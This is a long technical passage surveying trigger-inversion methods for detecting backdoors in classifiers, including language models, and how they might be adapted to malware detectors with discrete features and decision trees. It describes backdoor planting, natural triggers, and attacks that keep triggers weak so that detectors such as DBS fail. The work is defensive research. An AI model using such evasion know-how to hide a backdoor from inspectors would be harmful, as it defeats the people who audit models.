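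The reference models also have to resemble the suspect in everything except the backdoor. Some evidence comes from MNTD, another detector Qiu and colleagues examined, which trains a second classifier on thousands of clean and backdoored reference models to tell the two apart. When they took the decision threshold from the reference models used in training, accuracy on new models was about 50%, the same as guessing. The new models differed in details such as the number of passes over the training data, and changing only that number could push the AUC down towards 0.5. MNTD uses a model's outputs, not trigger sizes, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But vendors rarely tell customers how they trained a model, and a customer's own models will differ from the vendor's in much more than the number of passes.

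The only direct test of trigger reconstruction on security classifiers was discouraging. Yang, Chen and colleagues compared the sizes of triggers reconstructed from clean and poisoned Android classifiers and saw no clear difference, although they used a selective kind of trigger that is especially hard to reconstruct.

In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) tried to detect backdoors without reference models. Their statistic, expected transferability, measures how often a change found for one input also flips the classification of others. A change tailored to one input should rarely flip others, while a change that exploits a backdoor should flip almost all of them. They report that one fixed threshold worked for all the image tasks and attacks they tried. The statistic can be used with only two classes because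 it is calculated separately for each class. Like comparison with clean models, the method assumes that no change flips almost all inputs in an unpoisoned model.

### Natural triggers

For images, that assumption was in doubt before anyone proposed trigger inversion. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single faint pattern, added to the whole picture, makes a normally trained network misclassify most natural images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argued that most types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in clean models.

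These natural triggers can be as small as planted ones. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes one in a publicly available image network. A patch of 25 × 25 pixels showing something like the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird, makes the network mistake 78% of hummingbirds for juncos. The patch works because the network has learned what juncos look like and responds to even part of one. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a run of Neural Cleanse on an unpoisoned class, "airplane", in which the reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane and worked nearly every time.

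In the second round of the TrojAI competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones, according to Liu and colleagues. In one clean model, two of the classes were both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle, so a patch the size of the symbol turned one into the other. Planted triggers in that round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues set ABS, a scanner that starts from suspicious neurons, to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models. A lower limit gives fewer false alarms but misses the larger planted triggers.

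There is evidence of natural triggers in malware classifiers. For Windows programs, the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) reports that Labaca-Castro and colleagues found one short, fixed sequence of file changes that lets most malware past an unpoisoned classifier while the programs keep working. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) gives lower figures for alterations that were computed for individual malware samples but recurred exactly in several of them. These evaded the detectors on average 20% of the time on the Drebin data, and 4.7% and 3.3% of the time on two other datasets, with peaks of 77%, 21% and 14% respectively. The detectors had defences against such attacks, and the alterations had not been optimized to work on many samples. A search designed for that purpose would probably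 do better.

Natural triggers can cause two errors in the comparison with clean models. If most clean malware classifiers share the same shortcut, such as labeling anything that resembles a well-known installer as benign, their reconstructed triggers will all be small. Suppose the nine reference sizes are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The median is 4 and the denominator is 1.48, so a backdoored suspect with a three-feature trigger has an index of only 0.67 and passes. If the suspect is clean but has learned a shortcut that the reference models lack, the test flags it. The comparison works only if natural triggers in clean models are larger than the planted one and similar in size from model to model. No published measurement seems to establish whether this is true of malware classifiers.

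One could exclude known shortcuts from the search. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* excludes words that naturally go with the suspected response. For programs, the search could exclude features such as a valid signature. But an attacker can build a trigger from ordinary benign features, and the search would miss it if those features were excluded.

Researchers also disagree about how much it matters whether a trigger is planted or natural. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) treats any small change that flips the classification of nearly all inputs as a vulnerability, whether or not anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues concluded from the TrojAI program that natural triggers make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. Someone deciding whether to deploy a malware detector might agree that the distinction matters little. Liu and colleagues argue, however,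 that natural triggers are inevitable wherever classes resemble each other, so a scanner that reports them all would flag a large share of models that nobody has attacked. The remedy also differs, because a planted trigger means that somebody has tampered with the data or the model and its owner should stop using it, whereas a natural one may only call for better training data. Liu and colleagues did, however, find planted backdoors easier to remove.

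### How Ex-Ray tells them apart

Ex-Ray, the method of Liu and colleagues, examines the features that make up a trigger reconstructed by another scanner. Unlike a planted trigger, a natural one should consist of the features that already distinguish the two classes, as the beak distinguishes juncos from hummingbirds.

Ex-Ray makes this comparison on the neurons of a late layer of the network. Call the class of the original images *V* (victim) and the class they flip to *T* (target). Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons with a two-way property. Copying their values from *T* images into *V* images must change the prediction to *T*, and copying them from *V* images into *T* images must change it to *V*. It computes one such set, *M*₁, from ordinary images of the two classes, and a second one, *M*₂, from *V* images with and without the reconstructed trigger. Each set is a list of numbers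 between 0 and 1, one per neuron. The trigger counts as natural if the two sets overlap enough:

Σ min(*M*₁, *M*₂) > β × min(Σ*M*₁, Σ*M*₂),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1.

For example, take a layer of five neurons with *M*₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If the trigger's set is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8), the overlap is 1.8 and the smaller of the two sums is also 1.8, a ratio of 1, so the trigger is natural. If the trigger's set is (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.3), the overlap is 0.3 out of 1.8, a ratio of 0.17, and the trigger looks planted. Because the search for these sets is partly random, Ex-Ray also checks whether each set works in place of the other, and calls the trigger natural if both do.

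The copying has to work in both directions because a trigger can flip a prediction either by adding evidence for *T* or by covering up evidence for *V*. Copying in one direction can miss the second kind. The copy-and-flip test for malware had the same problem, so it needed a control with neutral values.

On the second-round TrojAI models with polygon-shaped triggers, ABS alone caught 254 of 276 backdoored models but wrongly flagged 218 of the 552 clean ones. Adding Ex-Ray cut the false alarms to 19 and the correct detections to 198, raising overall accuracy from 71% to 88%. Across all the model sets Liu and colleagues tried, Ex-Ray removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the correct detections. They also tried comparing the neurons that attribution methods rank highest. On the polygon models, doing this with DeepLift left only 11 false alarms but caught just 152 backdoored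 models.

The overlap test has a weakness on malware that doesn't show up in the image results. Two road signs may differ in only one small symbol, so *M*₁ is small. Malicious and benign programs differ in many ways, and a set of neurons that turns any malware into any benign program and back would probably include most of the layer. If *M*₁ is all ones, then min(*M*₁, *M*₂) is *M*₂, the ratio is 1, and Ex-Ray classifies every trigger as natural, including the planted ones. Comparing one malware family with one narrow group of benign programs might avoid this. The method also doesn't apply to decision trees, which have no layers.

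*Pick your Poison* proposes a different way to exclude natural triggers, which also provides the missing reference model. The defender repairs a copy of the suspect network as though it had a backdoor, keeps the original, and searches for a trigger that fools the original but not the repaired copy. A planted trigger should fool only the original, while the airplane-shaped trigger should fool both and so be excluded. The result therefore depends on the repair removing the backdoor but leaving the natural shortcuts intact.

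### Other assumptions about the trigger

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. *BEAGLE* (2023) illustrates with several attacks that an inversion method suited to one kind of trigger may fail on another, which is a problem for a defender who doesn't know what kind to look for. Later methods replaced the assumption that the trigger is small with assumptions about what happens inside the network.

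ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) assumes that one neuron or a small group carries the backdoor. It varies the activation of one neuron at a time, holding the others in its layer fixed, and checks whether the score of any class rises sharply. It then reconstructs a trigger for each of the ten most suspicious neurons and reports a backdoor if one of these triggers works on more than 88% of clean images. ABS doesn't compare classes, so the two-class proof doesn't apply to it. Its weakness is the assumption about neurons. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, ABS detected backdoors when half of the training images were poisoned but missed them at 11%, even though the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. They suspect that lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over many neurons. Clean-label attacks on malware classifiers often poison around 1% of the training data.

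FeatureRE, from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), can find triggers that are not fixed patterns in the image, such as a change in the style of the whole picture. It does this by assuming that triggered inputs, however different they look, lie close to a common hyperplane in the outputs of an inner layer. Its average detection accuracy over four datasets and seven attacks was 93%. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the idea. It assumes that the trigger is simple in some representation of the input, not necessarily the pixels, and searches for the representation and the trigger together, using a reversible transformation to get back to an image.

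Both methods rely on the backdoor being clearly separable from ordinary features inside the network. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that this often holds for elaborate triggers but may fail for the simplest one, a BadNets patch, whose effect on the inner layers is less distinct. A more recent method of this type, BTI-DBF, missed such patches. BAN instead adds small disturbances to the network's weights, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images, and uses a mask to focus on the features that contribute least to correct predictions. The errors spread over all the classes in a clean network but concentrate in the attacker's class in a backdoored one, because the disturbances activate the backdoor. BAN's detection rate was on average about 10% higher than BTI-DBF's.

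This symptom also stops being useful when there are only two classes. If a disturbed network misclassifies malware, it can only label it benign, so all the errors on malware fall in the attacker's class whether or not there is a backdoor. A defender could check whether the disturbances cause more errors on malware than on benign files, but would again need clean models to know how large that difference is in an ordinary classifier.

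### Searching without gradients

All these methods need access to the network's weights, and most use gradients, so they can't be applied to decision trees or to products that return only a verdict and a score. DeBackdoor needs only the scores. Popovic and colleagues designed it for a developer who has a single third-party model, a few clean inputs and no access to the model's internals.

It searches for the trigger with the highest attack success rate, which is a poor guide in its raw form. Suppose a candidate raises a malware file's probability of being benign from 40% to 45%. The classifier still calls the file malicious, so the success rate stays the same and the search doesn't learn that it is getting closer. Popovic and colleagues therefore replace the yes/no count with a smooth curve. For each triggered input, δ is the probability of the target class minus that of the strongest other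 class, and the smoothed success rate is the average of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)).

Here λ sets how steep the curve is. In the example, δ rises from −0.2 to −0.1, which with λ = 10 increases the file's contribution from 0.12 to 0.27.

DeBackdoor searches by simulated annealing. It starts from a random trigger and repeatedly tries a small random modification, such as a different pixel value or position. It keeps every modification that raises the smoothed rate. Early on, it also keeps many modifications that lower it, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger, and it keeps fewer of these as the search goes on. Two earlier methods that also need no gradients, AEVA and B3D, accept only improvements, and they decide whether a model is backdoored by looking for an outlier among the classes. DeBackdoor judges each class on its own and counts the model as backdoored if a trigger reaches a smoothed rate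 above 95%, a rule that makes sense even with two classes.

On the 2,000 models of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, DeBackdoor had an AUC of 1.0 for every dataset and trigger type except patches on handwritten digits, where its AUC was 0.9. The planted digit patches could be as large as 10 × 10 pixels on a 28 × 28 image, so the search could use patches big enough to redraw the digit. Whenever DeBackdoor got the target class wrong on a backdoored digit model, the class it returned was 8. Patches that redraw another digit as an 8 are easy to find, and they are another case of natural triggers. A search over program features would likewise need a limit on how many it can change, because changing enough of them turns any malware into a benign file.

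The fixed threshold is also less reliable than the AUC suggests. For LIRA, an attack that uses faint noise as its trigger, the average smoothed rate of backdoored models ranged from 59% to 99% depending on the dataset and the version of the attack, while clean models averaged between 10% and 16%. The AUC is perfect because the two groups are far apart, but a threshold of 95% would miss many backdoored models. To set a better threshold, the defender needs to know what clean models score, and he can't learn that from a single model supplied by a third party.

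Defenders who have a model's weights still use gradient-based inversion. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), for models that link images and text, uses gradients to reconstruct a trigger for each class and looks for an outlier. For language models, *CSO-LLM* (2026) builds candidate triggers one word fragment at a time. Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, especially on the larger models, but they add that the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt a method to a new kind of data. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) point out in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* that trigger inversion is also of little use against backdoors built into a network's structure.

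Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor only on images. Its trigger templates describe patches, blends and distortions of a picture, so to use it on an EMBER classifier, the defender would have to replace them with a template for programs, such as "at most five features, each set to a value that occurs in real files". The search would need only the classifier's scores, so it could run on decision trees as well as neural networks.

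## Features that take only discrete values

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger in small steps, which suits pixels. Most features of programs and apps take only discrete values, so the search passes through values that these features cannot have and may stop at one.

### Counts, yes/no features, categories and hash bins

Large counts are the easiest discrete features to handle, because rounding a file size of 40,312.4 bytes to 40,312 changes almost nothing. Rounding small counts is riskier, because 3.4 sections must become 3 or 4 and the classifier may treat those two numbers differently.

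A Drebin vector contains only zeros and ones. If the search sets the SEND_SMS permission to 0.25, the resulting vector does not describe any app. A network trained on Drebin vectors had no such values in its training data, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary.

The values of a categorical feature have no natural order. If a classifier codes processor types as 0, 1, 2 and 3, a search that moves from 1 to 3 passes through 2, which is another type and not a midpoint between them. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each type its own yes/no feature, exactly one of which is 1. But the search can then return 0.5 for two types, or 1 for both, and no file has either combination of values.

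The hash bins in an EMBER vector hold whole numbers, so they need rounding too.

### Forty features at a quarter strength

Suppose a linear classifier uses yes/no features, 40 of which each push the score 0.5 towards "benign" when present. The malware samples have none of them, and the defender is looking for a trigger that shifts their scores by 5. Two possible masks are:

| Mask | Shift | Sum of mask values | Shift after rounding |
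|---|---|---|---|
| 40 features at 0.25 | 40 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 features at 1 | 10 × 1 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 | 5 |

The Neural Cleanse objective depends only on the classification loss and the sum of the mask values. The two masks produce equal shifts, and therefore the same loss, and their values have the same sum, so the objective rates them equally, even though rounding reduces every value in the first to zero. A gradient search will probably find the first mask, because all 40 features have the same weight and therefore the same gradient. If they start at equal values, they rise together until each reaches 0.25.

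A different rounding threshold doesn't solve this. Neural Cleanse converts the mask to zeros and ones at a preset threshold, according to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. At a threshold of 0.2, all 40 features become 1 and the trigger works, but it looks four times as large as necessary. Since trigger size is used to decide whether a model has a backdoor, the choice of threshold could change the result.

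In a linear model, the problem arises only when weights are equal or nearly so. If they differ, raising features to 1 in order of weight, largest first, reaches a given shift with the smallest mask sum and leaves at most one feature at a fraction. This is not guaranteed in a neural network. If a quarter of a feature has half the feature's full effect, 20 features at 0.25 give a shift of 5 with a mask sum of 5. Ten whole features give the same shift with a mask sum of 10, so the penalty is lower for the invalid answer.

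Something similar happens in language models, which convert each word or word fragment into a vector of numbers (768 in BERT). *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes a backdoored model whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search over possible vectors found one that flipped the model's classification of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only 25% of them.

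### Penalties and random draws

One remedy is a penalty that counts the changed features instead of adding up their mask values. A count has no useful gradient, so in practice the penalty has to be a smooth approximation. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities* describes one called DualTanh, which uses two tanh functions, one for increases and one for decreases. The tanh function rises steeply from zero, then levels off near 1. If a feature with mask value *m* adds tanh(10*m*) to the penalty, a feature at 0.25 adds 0.99 and one at 1 adds 1.00. The 40 features at 0.25 then add 39.5 in total, and the ten at 1 add 10.

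The valid answer scores clearly better under this objective, but a gradient search may still not reach it. The 40 features still have identical gradients, so the search cannot pick which ten to keep unless their starting values differ. The steep penalty near zero can also exclude a trigger feature that has little effect until the others are present.

Another remedy is to treat the 0.25 as a probability. At each step the search draws a 0 or a 1 for every feature, classifies the resulting vector, and adjusts the probabilities. In the example, a draw sets ten of the 40 features to 1 on average. A malware file with a score of 4.2 needs at least nine features set to 1 to pass as benign, and only about 70% of draws have that many. Ten features with probability 1 always suffice, so the search now favors this solution over 40 features at 0.25.

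Random draws don't have gradients, so methods that rely on them use the Gumbel-softmax, a formula that imitates the draws with values close to 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues adapted one such method, GBDA, from generating adversarial text to reconstructing triggers, but it still returned fractions. For the trigger "immensity", the word fragments GBDA ranked highest flipped the classification of 70% of the sentences, compared with 100% for the real trigger.

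### DBS: lowering the temperature

The best-documented precedent for discrete features is text, where a trigger word is either present or absent. Two 2022 methods, DBS and PICCOLO, handle the rounding problem differently.

DBS comes from Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*. It looks for a trigger of ten tokens (words or word fragments). For each position, it keeps a weight *w* for every token in the model's dictionary, 30,522 of them for BERT, and converts the weights into shares:

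αⱼ = exp(*w*ⱼ / λ) / Σᵢ exp(*w*ᵢ / λ).

The candidate at that position is a mixture of all the tokens in these proportions. The number λ is called the temperature. For three tokens with weights 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives shares of 51%, 31% and 19%. At a temperature of 0.2, the first token's share is 99.3%, so the mixture is practically a real token.

At a high temperature, gradients lead smoothly to a mixture that flips the predictions but corresponds to no token. A low temperature forces the search to choose real tokens, but the search easily gets stuck on one that doesn't work. DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and checks the classification loss at regular intervals. If the loss is below a set bound, DBS halves the temperature. Otherwise it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the weights to move the search elsewhere.

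There is ordinarily no way to know during optimization whether a good solution is the best one. Shen and colleagues get around this by assuming that a planted trigger works almost every time and so has a very small loss. A candidate without a small loss must therefore be wrong, and the search should backtrack.

DBS was tested on more than 1,500 language models from the TrojAI competition, about half of them backdoored, and compared with other search methods. The accuracies below are for the test sets. The genetic search ran on a smaller sample because it was slow.

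| Method | How it searches | Sentiment | Named entities | Question answering | Seconds per sentiment model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Mixtures, falling temperature | 95.4% | 91.6% | 90.5% | 202 |
| UAT | Whole tokens, guided by gradients | 85.4% | 89.7% | 78.3% | 251 |
| ASCC | Mixtures, penalty for spreading out | 76.6% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 209 |
| Genetic search | Whole tokens, no gradients | 79.8% | 63.8% | 66.7% | 1,736 |

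Both parts of the temperature schedule, lowering the temperature and backing up, improve accuracy. On 40 models per task, the full method was 92.5% to 97.5% accurate. When the temperature never fell, accuracy was 60% to 62.5%, because invalid mixtures made clean models look backdoored. Without backing up, accuracy was 85% to 90%, and most of the errors were missed backdoors.

An attacker who controls the training can exploit the assumption about small losses. Shen and colleagues trained models in a way that kept the loss on triggered inputs from becoming very small. At a moderate setting, the triggers still worked 79% to 85% of the time, and DBS was 80% to 85% accurate. At the strongest setting, DBS's accuracy fell to between 55% and 65%, not far above guessing, but the triggers worked only about half the time. Shen and colleagues consider such an attack ineffective, though a malware author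 who can release many variants of a program might still find it useful. Clean-label triggers can also be this weak without the attacker trying to weaken them, as some of Utomo and colleagues' variants were.

### PICCOLO: searching for whole words

PICCOLO addresses the further problem that some discrete values belong together. For example, the word "immensity" consists of the fragments "im", "men" and "sity". When GBDA searched three positions independently, the same three fragments, "im", "van" and "duty", scored highest in each. PICCOLO instead searches over a list of about 7,000 common words and uses a fixed matrix to convert each word into its fragments. Raising the weight of "immensity" therefore raises the weights of all three of its fragments together, each in its correct position.

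PICCOLO also constrains the weights less tightly than GBDA, rescaling them to sum to 1 only every 30 steps. It then takes the 10 or 20 most likely words from each of two positions and tests them singly and in pairs. Ten words from each position give 20 single words and 190 pairs. If any word or pair flips the label of more than 90% of the sentences, PICCOLO reports a backdoor.

This direct test fails for long triggers. One model in the competition had a seven-word trigger, and no single word or pair of words from it worked well. Three of the words together did, but the search ranked one of them only 330th, and there are 5.9 million ways to choose three words from the top 330. PICCOLO therefore has a second test that doesn't need the complete trigger. It trains a small linear model to recognize whether a given word is present in a sentence from the network's internal summary of that sentence.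 It then measures how strongly the network's output depends on the parts of the summary that the linear model uses. In the model with the seven-word trigger, the strongest candidate word scored 193, above the threshold of 170. The highest score in a clean comparison model was 119.

On the DistilBERT models in the test set of the sixth TrojAI round, PICCOLO was 91.7% accurate and GBDA 64.6%. Liu and colleagues also removed one component of PICCOLO at a time. Overall accuracy in that round fell from 90.7% to 81.9% when PICCOLO searched for fragments instead of words, to 77.6% with ordinary softmax weights, and to 76.9% without the second test. PICCOLO detected 58% of models whose trigger words were missing from its word list, and 83% after Liu and colleagues expanded the list to 14,000 words, including the trigger words.

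These results have not held up well on newer kinds of models and backdoors. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that PICCOLO barely converges on backdoors planted in a general-purpose language model before the model is adapted to a task. In *CSO-LLM* (June 2026), PICCOLO scored at most 4 out of 30 on recovering triggers from several small language models. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.61 for DBS, GBDA and three other discrete searches on large language models, against 0.98 for BAIT, which reconstructs the text the attacker wants the model to produce instead of the trigger. BAIT's approach does not help with malware, where the attacker's target is just the label "benign".

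### From words to app features

The temperature schedule should transfer fairly directly to yes/no features. A defender could give the trigger ten slots, each holding a weighted mixture of the 40 features in the example. With equal weights, each slot assigns 1/40 to every feature, and the ten slots add up to 0.25 per feature, which is the invalid mask from before. As the temperature falls, each slot settles on one feature, so the result has at most ten whole features. The method also needs a rule for slots that choose the same feature, because a sentence can repeat a word but an app cannot have the same feature twice.

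For counts and categories, the search could choose a feature-value pair for each slot, such as "version number 7", with values taken from real files. Every value would be valid for its feature, although the combination might still be impossible to build. On Drebin vectors, ten slots need about 5.5 million weights, compared with about 305,000 for DBS on BERT, which makes the search larger but not impossible.

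A defender could handle hash bins with a matrix like PICCOLO's. The rule that assigns function names to bins is fixed, so the defender can list known names, compute their bins in advance, and search over names instead of bins. The same matrix could raise the total number of imports whenever a name is added. A name missing from the list matters less than a missing word does in PICCOLO, because another name in the same bin has the same effect on that bin. For the same reason, the search may return a name other than the attacker's.

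PICCOLO's second test is less promising for malware classifiers because it assumes that a clean model should not react strongly to an arbitrary word. A malware classifier reacts strongly to many features for good reasons, so a valid signature could easily pass the threshold. Sentiment classifiers have the same difficulty with words like "excellent". DBS handled this by checking candidates against a clean sentiment model, and PICCOLO can do so too. Sentiment models, like malware detectors, have only two classes, so the high accuracy on them is encouraging, but it was achieved with a clean reference model, which a malware analyst may not have. DBS also needed a set of example models to choose its threshold.

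### Searching over whole features

The defender can avoid rounding by trying only valid values. A greedy search starts with no changes, adds whichever single feature lowers the average malware score most, and repeats. In the linear example, this finds ten whole features in ten steps. But with 545,000 Drebin features and 100 malware samples, one step takes 54.5 million classifications.

UAT reduces computation by using gradients to estimate which replacement will help most, and it tries only real tokens. The gradient estimate is exact for a linear classifier with yes/no features. For a neural network, it can be in the wrong direction, which Shen and colleagues say is why UAT's loss fluctuates.

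A greedy search fails when a trigger works only as a combination. If neither the version number nor the section size has any effect without the other, nothing leads the search to select either. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in the model with the seven-word trigger. A search that builds up the phrase from the best single word misses "discern" because other words score higher alone.

Genetic search keeps a population of candidates, combines the best of them, and changes some at random. It can find a combination that the greedy search misses, but mostly by luck if the parts have no effect alone. Shen and colleagues tested a version with 300 candidates and ten generations, so it tried about 3,000 in all. An EMBER vector with 2,381 features has 2.8 million pairs of features, before counting the values they can take. The simulated annealing in DeBackdoor would have the same difficulty.

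Exhaustive search is practical only if the defender can first narrow down the features. The 17 features that Utomo and colleagues considered safe to modify, with ten candidate values each, give 13,600 possible two-feature triggers and 680,000 three-feature triggers. Testing all the three-feature triggers on 100 malware samples takes 68 million classifications, which is feasible for a fast classifier. Drebin's full feature set, by contrast, contains about 149 billion pairs of features. Unlike the other methods, an exhaustive search that finds nothing proves that no trigger of that size, built from those features and values, flips the tested samples.

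### Decision trees

Many malware classifiers are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the file has more than seven sections, and the ensemble adds up the numbers at the ends of the paths the file follows. Changing a feature slightly has no effect unless its value crosses one of the thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a search.

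One option is to soften the questions. In place of a sudden jump at a threshold *t*, the defender can use a smooth curve such as

1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *t*)/τ)),

which approaches the original jump as τ gets smaller. This is another temperature, and it involves the same compromise as in DBS. A large τ provides useful gradients for a model that differs from the real one, while a small τ restores the real model and its flat stretches.

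But the thresholds can also make a direct search easier. Suppose the trees split on the number of sections only at 3, 7 and 12. Then every file falls into one of four ranges (up to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 12, and above 12), and values in the same range have the same effect. A defender who has the trees therefore needs to test only one value from each range, and can ignore features that no tree uses. Two features can have a joint effect beyond their separate ones only if some path through a tree splits on both, so the defender can list those pairs and test them first. However, the search recovers only a range for each trigger feature, and an important feature may have hundreds of thresholds.

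A neural network trained to imitate the trees may not learn their backdoor, so inverting the network may not recover the trigger, although this approach seems simpler. If the defender trains the network on the trees' outputs for ordinary files, those outputs may not show how the trees respond to the trigger.

### A recent test on tabular data

Published tests of trigger inversion on tabular data seem to be rare. *CatBack* (November 2025) presents a backdoor attack on tables with both numbers and categories, and tests it against defences including Neural Cleanse. The tables cover census incomes, bank marketing, forest types, credit-card fraud and particle physics, not malware.

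To use gradients on categories, the researchers converted each one into a number based on how common it is. If *c* is the number of rows in a category and *c*ₘₐₓ the number in the most common one, the code is

(*c*ₘₐₓ − *c*) / (*c*ₘₐₓ − 1).

Categories with 600, 300 and 100 rows get the codes 0, 0.50 and 0.83. The attack computes one set of changes that pushes all rows towards the target class, then rounds each altered code to the nearest valid one. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the trigger usually worked more than 90% of the time.

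Rounding harms this attacker much less than it would a defender. The attacker rounds the trigger before planting it, so the model learns the rounded values. A defender has to round after the model is trained, and the rounded values may no longer set off the backdoor. The same difference applies to trees. The researchers computed changes on a neural network called TabNet, used them to poison the training data of XGBoost, a tree ensemble, and found the attack about as effective there. XGBoost learned the trigger from the poisoned rows, so this doesn't show that a defender could find a trigger in trained trees by searching a neural network.

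The researchers adapted Neural Cleanse to tables and ran it on three types of neural network for each of the five datasets. All 15 backdoored models had an index below the threshold of 2, which the researchers describe as a complete failure of the method. However, four of the datasets have only two classes, for which the index should always be 0.67. Eleven of the twelve backdoored two-class models scored between 0.66 and 0.68, as did nearly all the clean ones. Beatrix, another defence they tried, also standardizes its scores with the median and the MAD. For eleven of the same twelve models, the logarithm of its score was −0.394, which again corresponds to 0.67. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the search recovered the triggers.

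Only the forest data, with seven classes, allow a real test of Neural Cleanse, and it failed there. The three backdoored models had indices of 0.003, 1.52 and 0.005, while their clean counterparts had 0.009, 0.67 and 1.91, so a clean model had the highest index. The failure may be due to the form of CatBack's trigger rather than to discrete features. CatBack adds an amount to each feature and clips the result to the feature's range, so the final values differ from row to row. Neural Cleanse searches for a few fixed values that replace the original ones, and could miss such a trigger even if every feature were continuous.

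## Features that cannot be changed without breaking the program or the traffic

A search that tries only valid values for each feature can still return a trigger that nobody could build, because the values may be incompatible. For example, a program can have three sections in total or five writable sections, but not both. Attackers run into such limits because they have to produce a working file. A defender who knows these limits can use them to discard impossible candidates.

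### Conditions on a real change

Pierazzi and colleagues name four conditions that a change to a real program or other object must meet. They developed these conditions for evading unpoisoned classifiers, and Yang and colleagues later applied them to triggers.

- **Available transformations.** These are the kinds of change that someone can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The object has to behave as before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat them as equivalent if they pass a fixed set of tests.
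- **Plausibility.** An analyst who inspects the object should take it for an ordinary one.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change has to survive automatic cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

A defender searching for a trigger uses the available transformations to decide which candidates to try. He runs the behaviour tests at the end, by building the reconstructed trigger into a real piece of malware and checking that the malware still works. Plausibility is harder to use because it often takes human judgement. Requiring it may also exclude triggers that an attacker could use, since he can ignore plausibility if nobody inspects his files by hand.

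Preprocessing can also disable triggers. If a company strips unused permissions from every app before computing features, a trigger made of such permissions stops working and the search can skip it. This applies to the published attack by Severi, Meyer and colleagues, who built their Android triggers by adding permissions and hardware requests to the manifest. They took the technique from earlier work on evasion, which Pierazzi and colleagues had criticized because a program that detects unused permissions could undo the changes.

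### When an empty search means something

Some of these conditions can be written as limits on the feature vector. For example, a feature might be allowed only to increase, or only to vary between two bounds. Pierazzi and colleagues call these limits Ω and the full set of conditions Γ. Γ is stricter, because a condition such as "looks ordinary to an analyst" has no exact equivalent in the vector.

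"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proves that a real modification can change an object's classification only if some change to its feature vector within the constraints Ω does so too. A defender can therefore rule out evasion of the classifier by a piece of malware without building any modified programs. If an exhaustive search finds no vector change within Ω that makes the classifier label the malware benign, then no real modification permitted by the problem-space constraints Γ does either. A search that covers only part of Ω can't establish this.

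A successful search proves less than a failed one, because the change it finds may be impossible to make in a real program or real traffic. Pierazzi and colleagues show that the change can be made if every vector change allowed by the constraints Ω corresponds exactly to a real modification. This is roughly true of images, where anyone can set each pixel independently. For programs it may be true of a few features, and a search confined to those features returns only triggers that can be built.

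### Side-effect features

The exact counterpart usually doesn't exist because one edit changes several features. Suppose an analyst wants to add a call to a system function. The call needs valid parameters, and the program may have to import other components before it can make the call. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term side-effect features for whatever changes only because the result has to be a valid object. If δ is the intended change and η the side effects, the modified program has the vector

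φ(*z*′) = *x* + δ + η.

η is zero for pixels, but for programs it can raise or lower the score, and the same insertion can produce a different η in two programs. Computing η in advance is generally impossible, so the practical course is to make the edit and extract the features again. Severi, Meyer and colleagues did this with PDF files, where edits also changed features based on file size.

Side effects complicate trigger inversion because the poisoned training files contained the side effects η as well as the intended trigger δ, and the classifier may have learned to respond to both. A search for the smallest effective set of features may then return some of the side effects and omit part of the intended trigger.

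The number of changed features is also a poor measure of how much work a trigger takes to insert. Inserting one piece of code may change twenty features at once, while a trigger with only two features may need two separate edits. Pierazzi and colleagues found something similar when they attacked a hardened version of Drebin's classifier, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They still got every app past it except those on which their editing software failed. The modified apps had overall statistics similar to those of the apps that evaded the ordinary classifier. A defender should therefore penalize the number of edits a candidate trigger requires, not the number of features it changes.

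The side effects of building a trigger into a real app occasionally help the defender. When Yang and colleagues did this, the side effects made the triggers for four of ten malware families work on other malware too, which brought those backdoors closer to the universal kind that most inversion methods assume.

### Seventeen of 2,351 features

Severi, Meyer and colleagues counted how many features of the original EMBER vector they could set to chosen values in arbitrary Windows programs.

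| Step | Features left |
|---|---|
| Full vector | 2,351 |
| Without hashed features | 35 |
| Without features that depend on several others | 17 |

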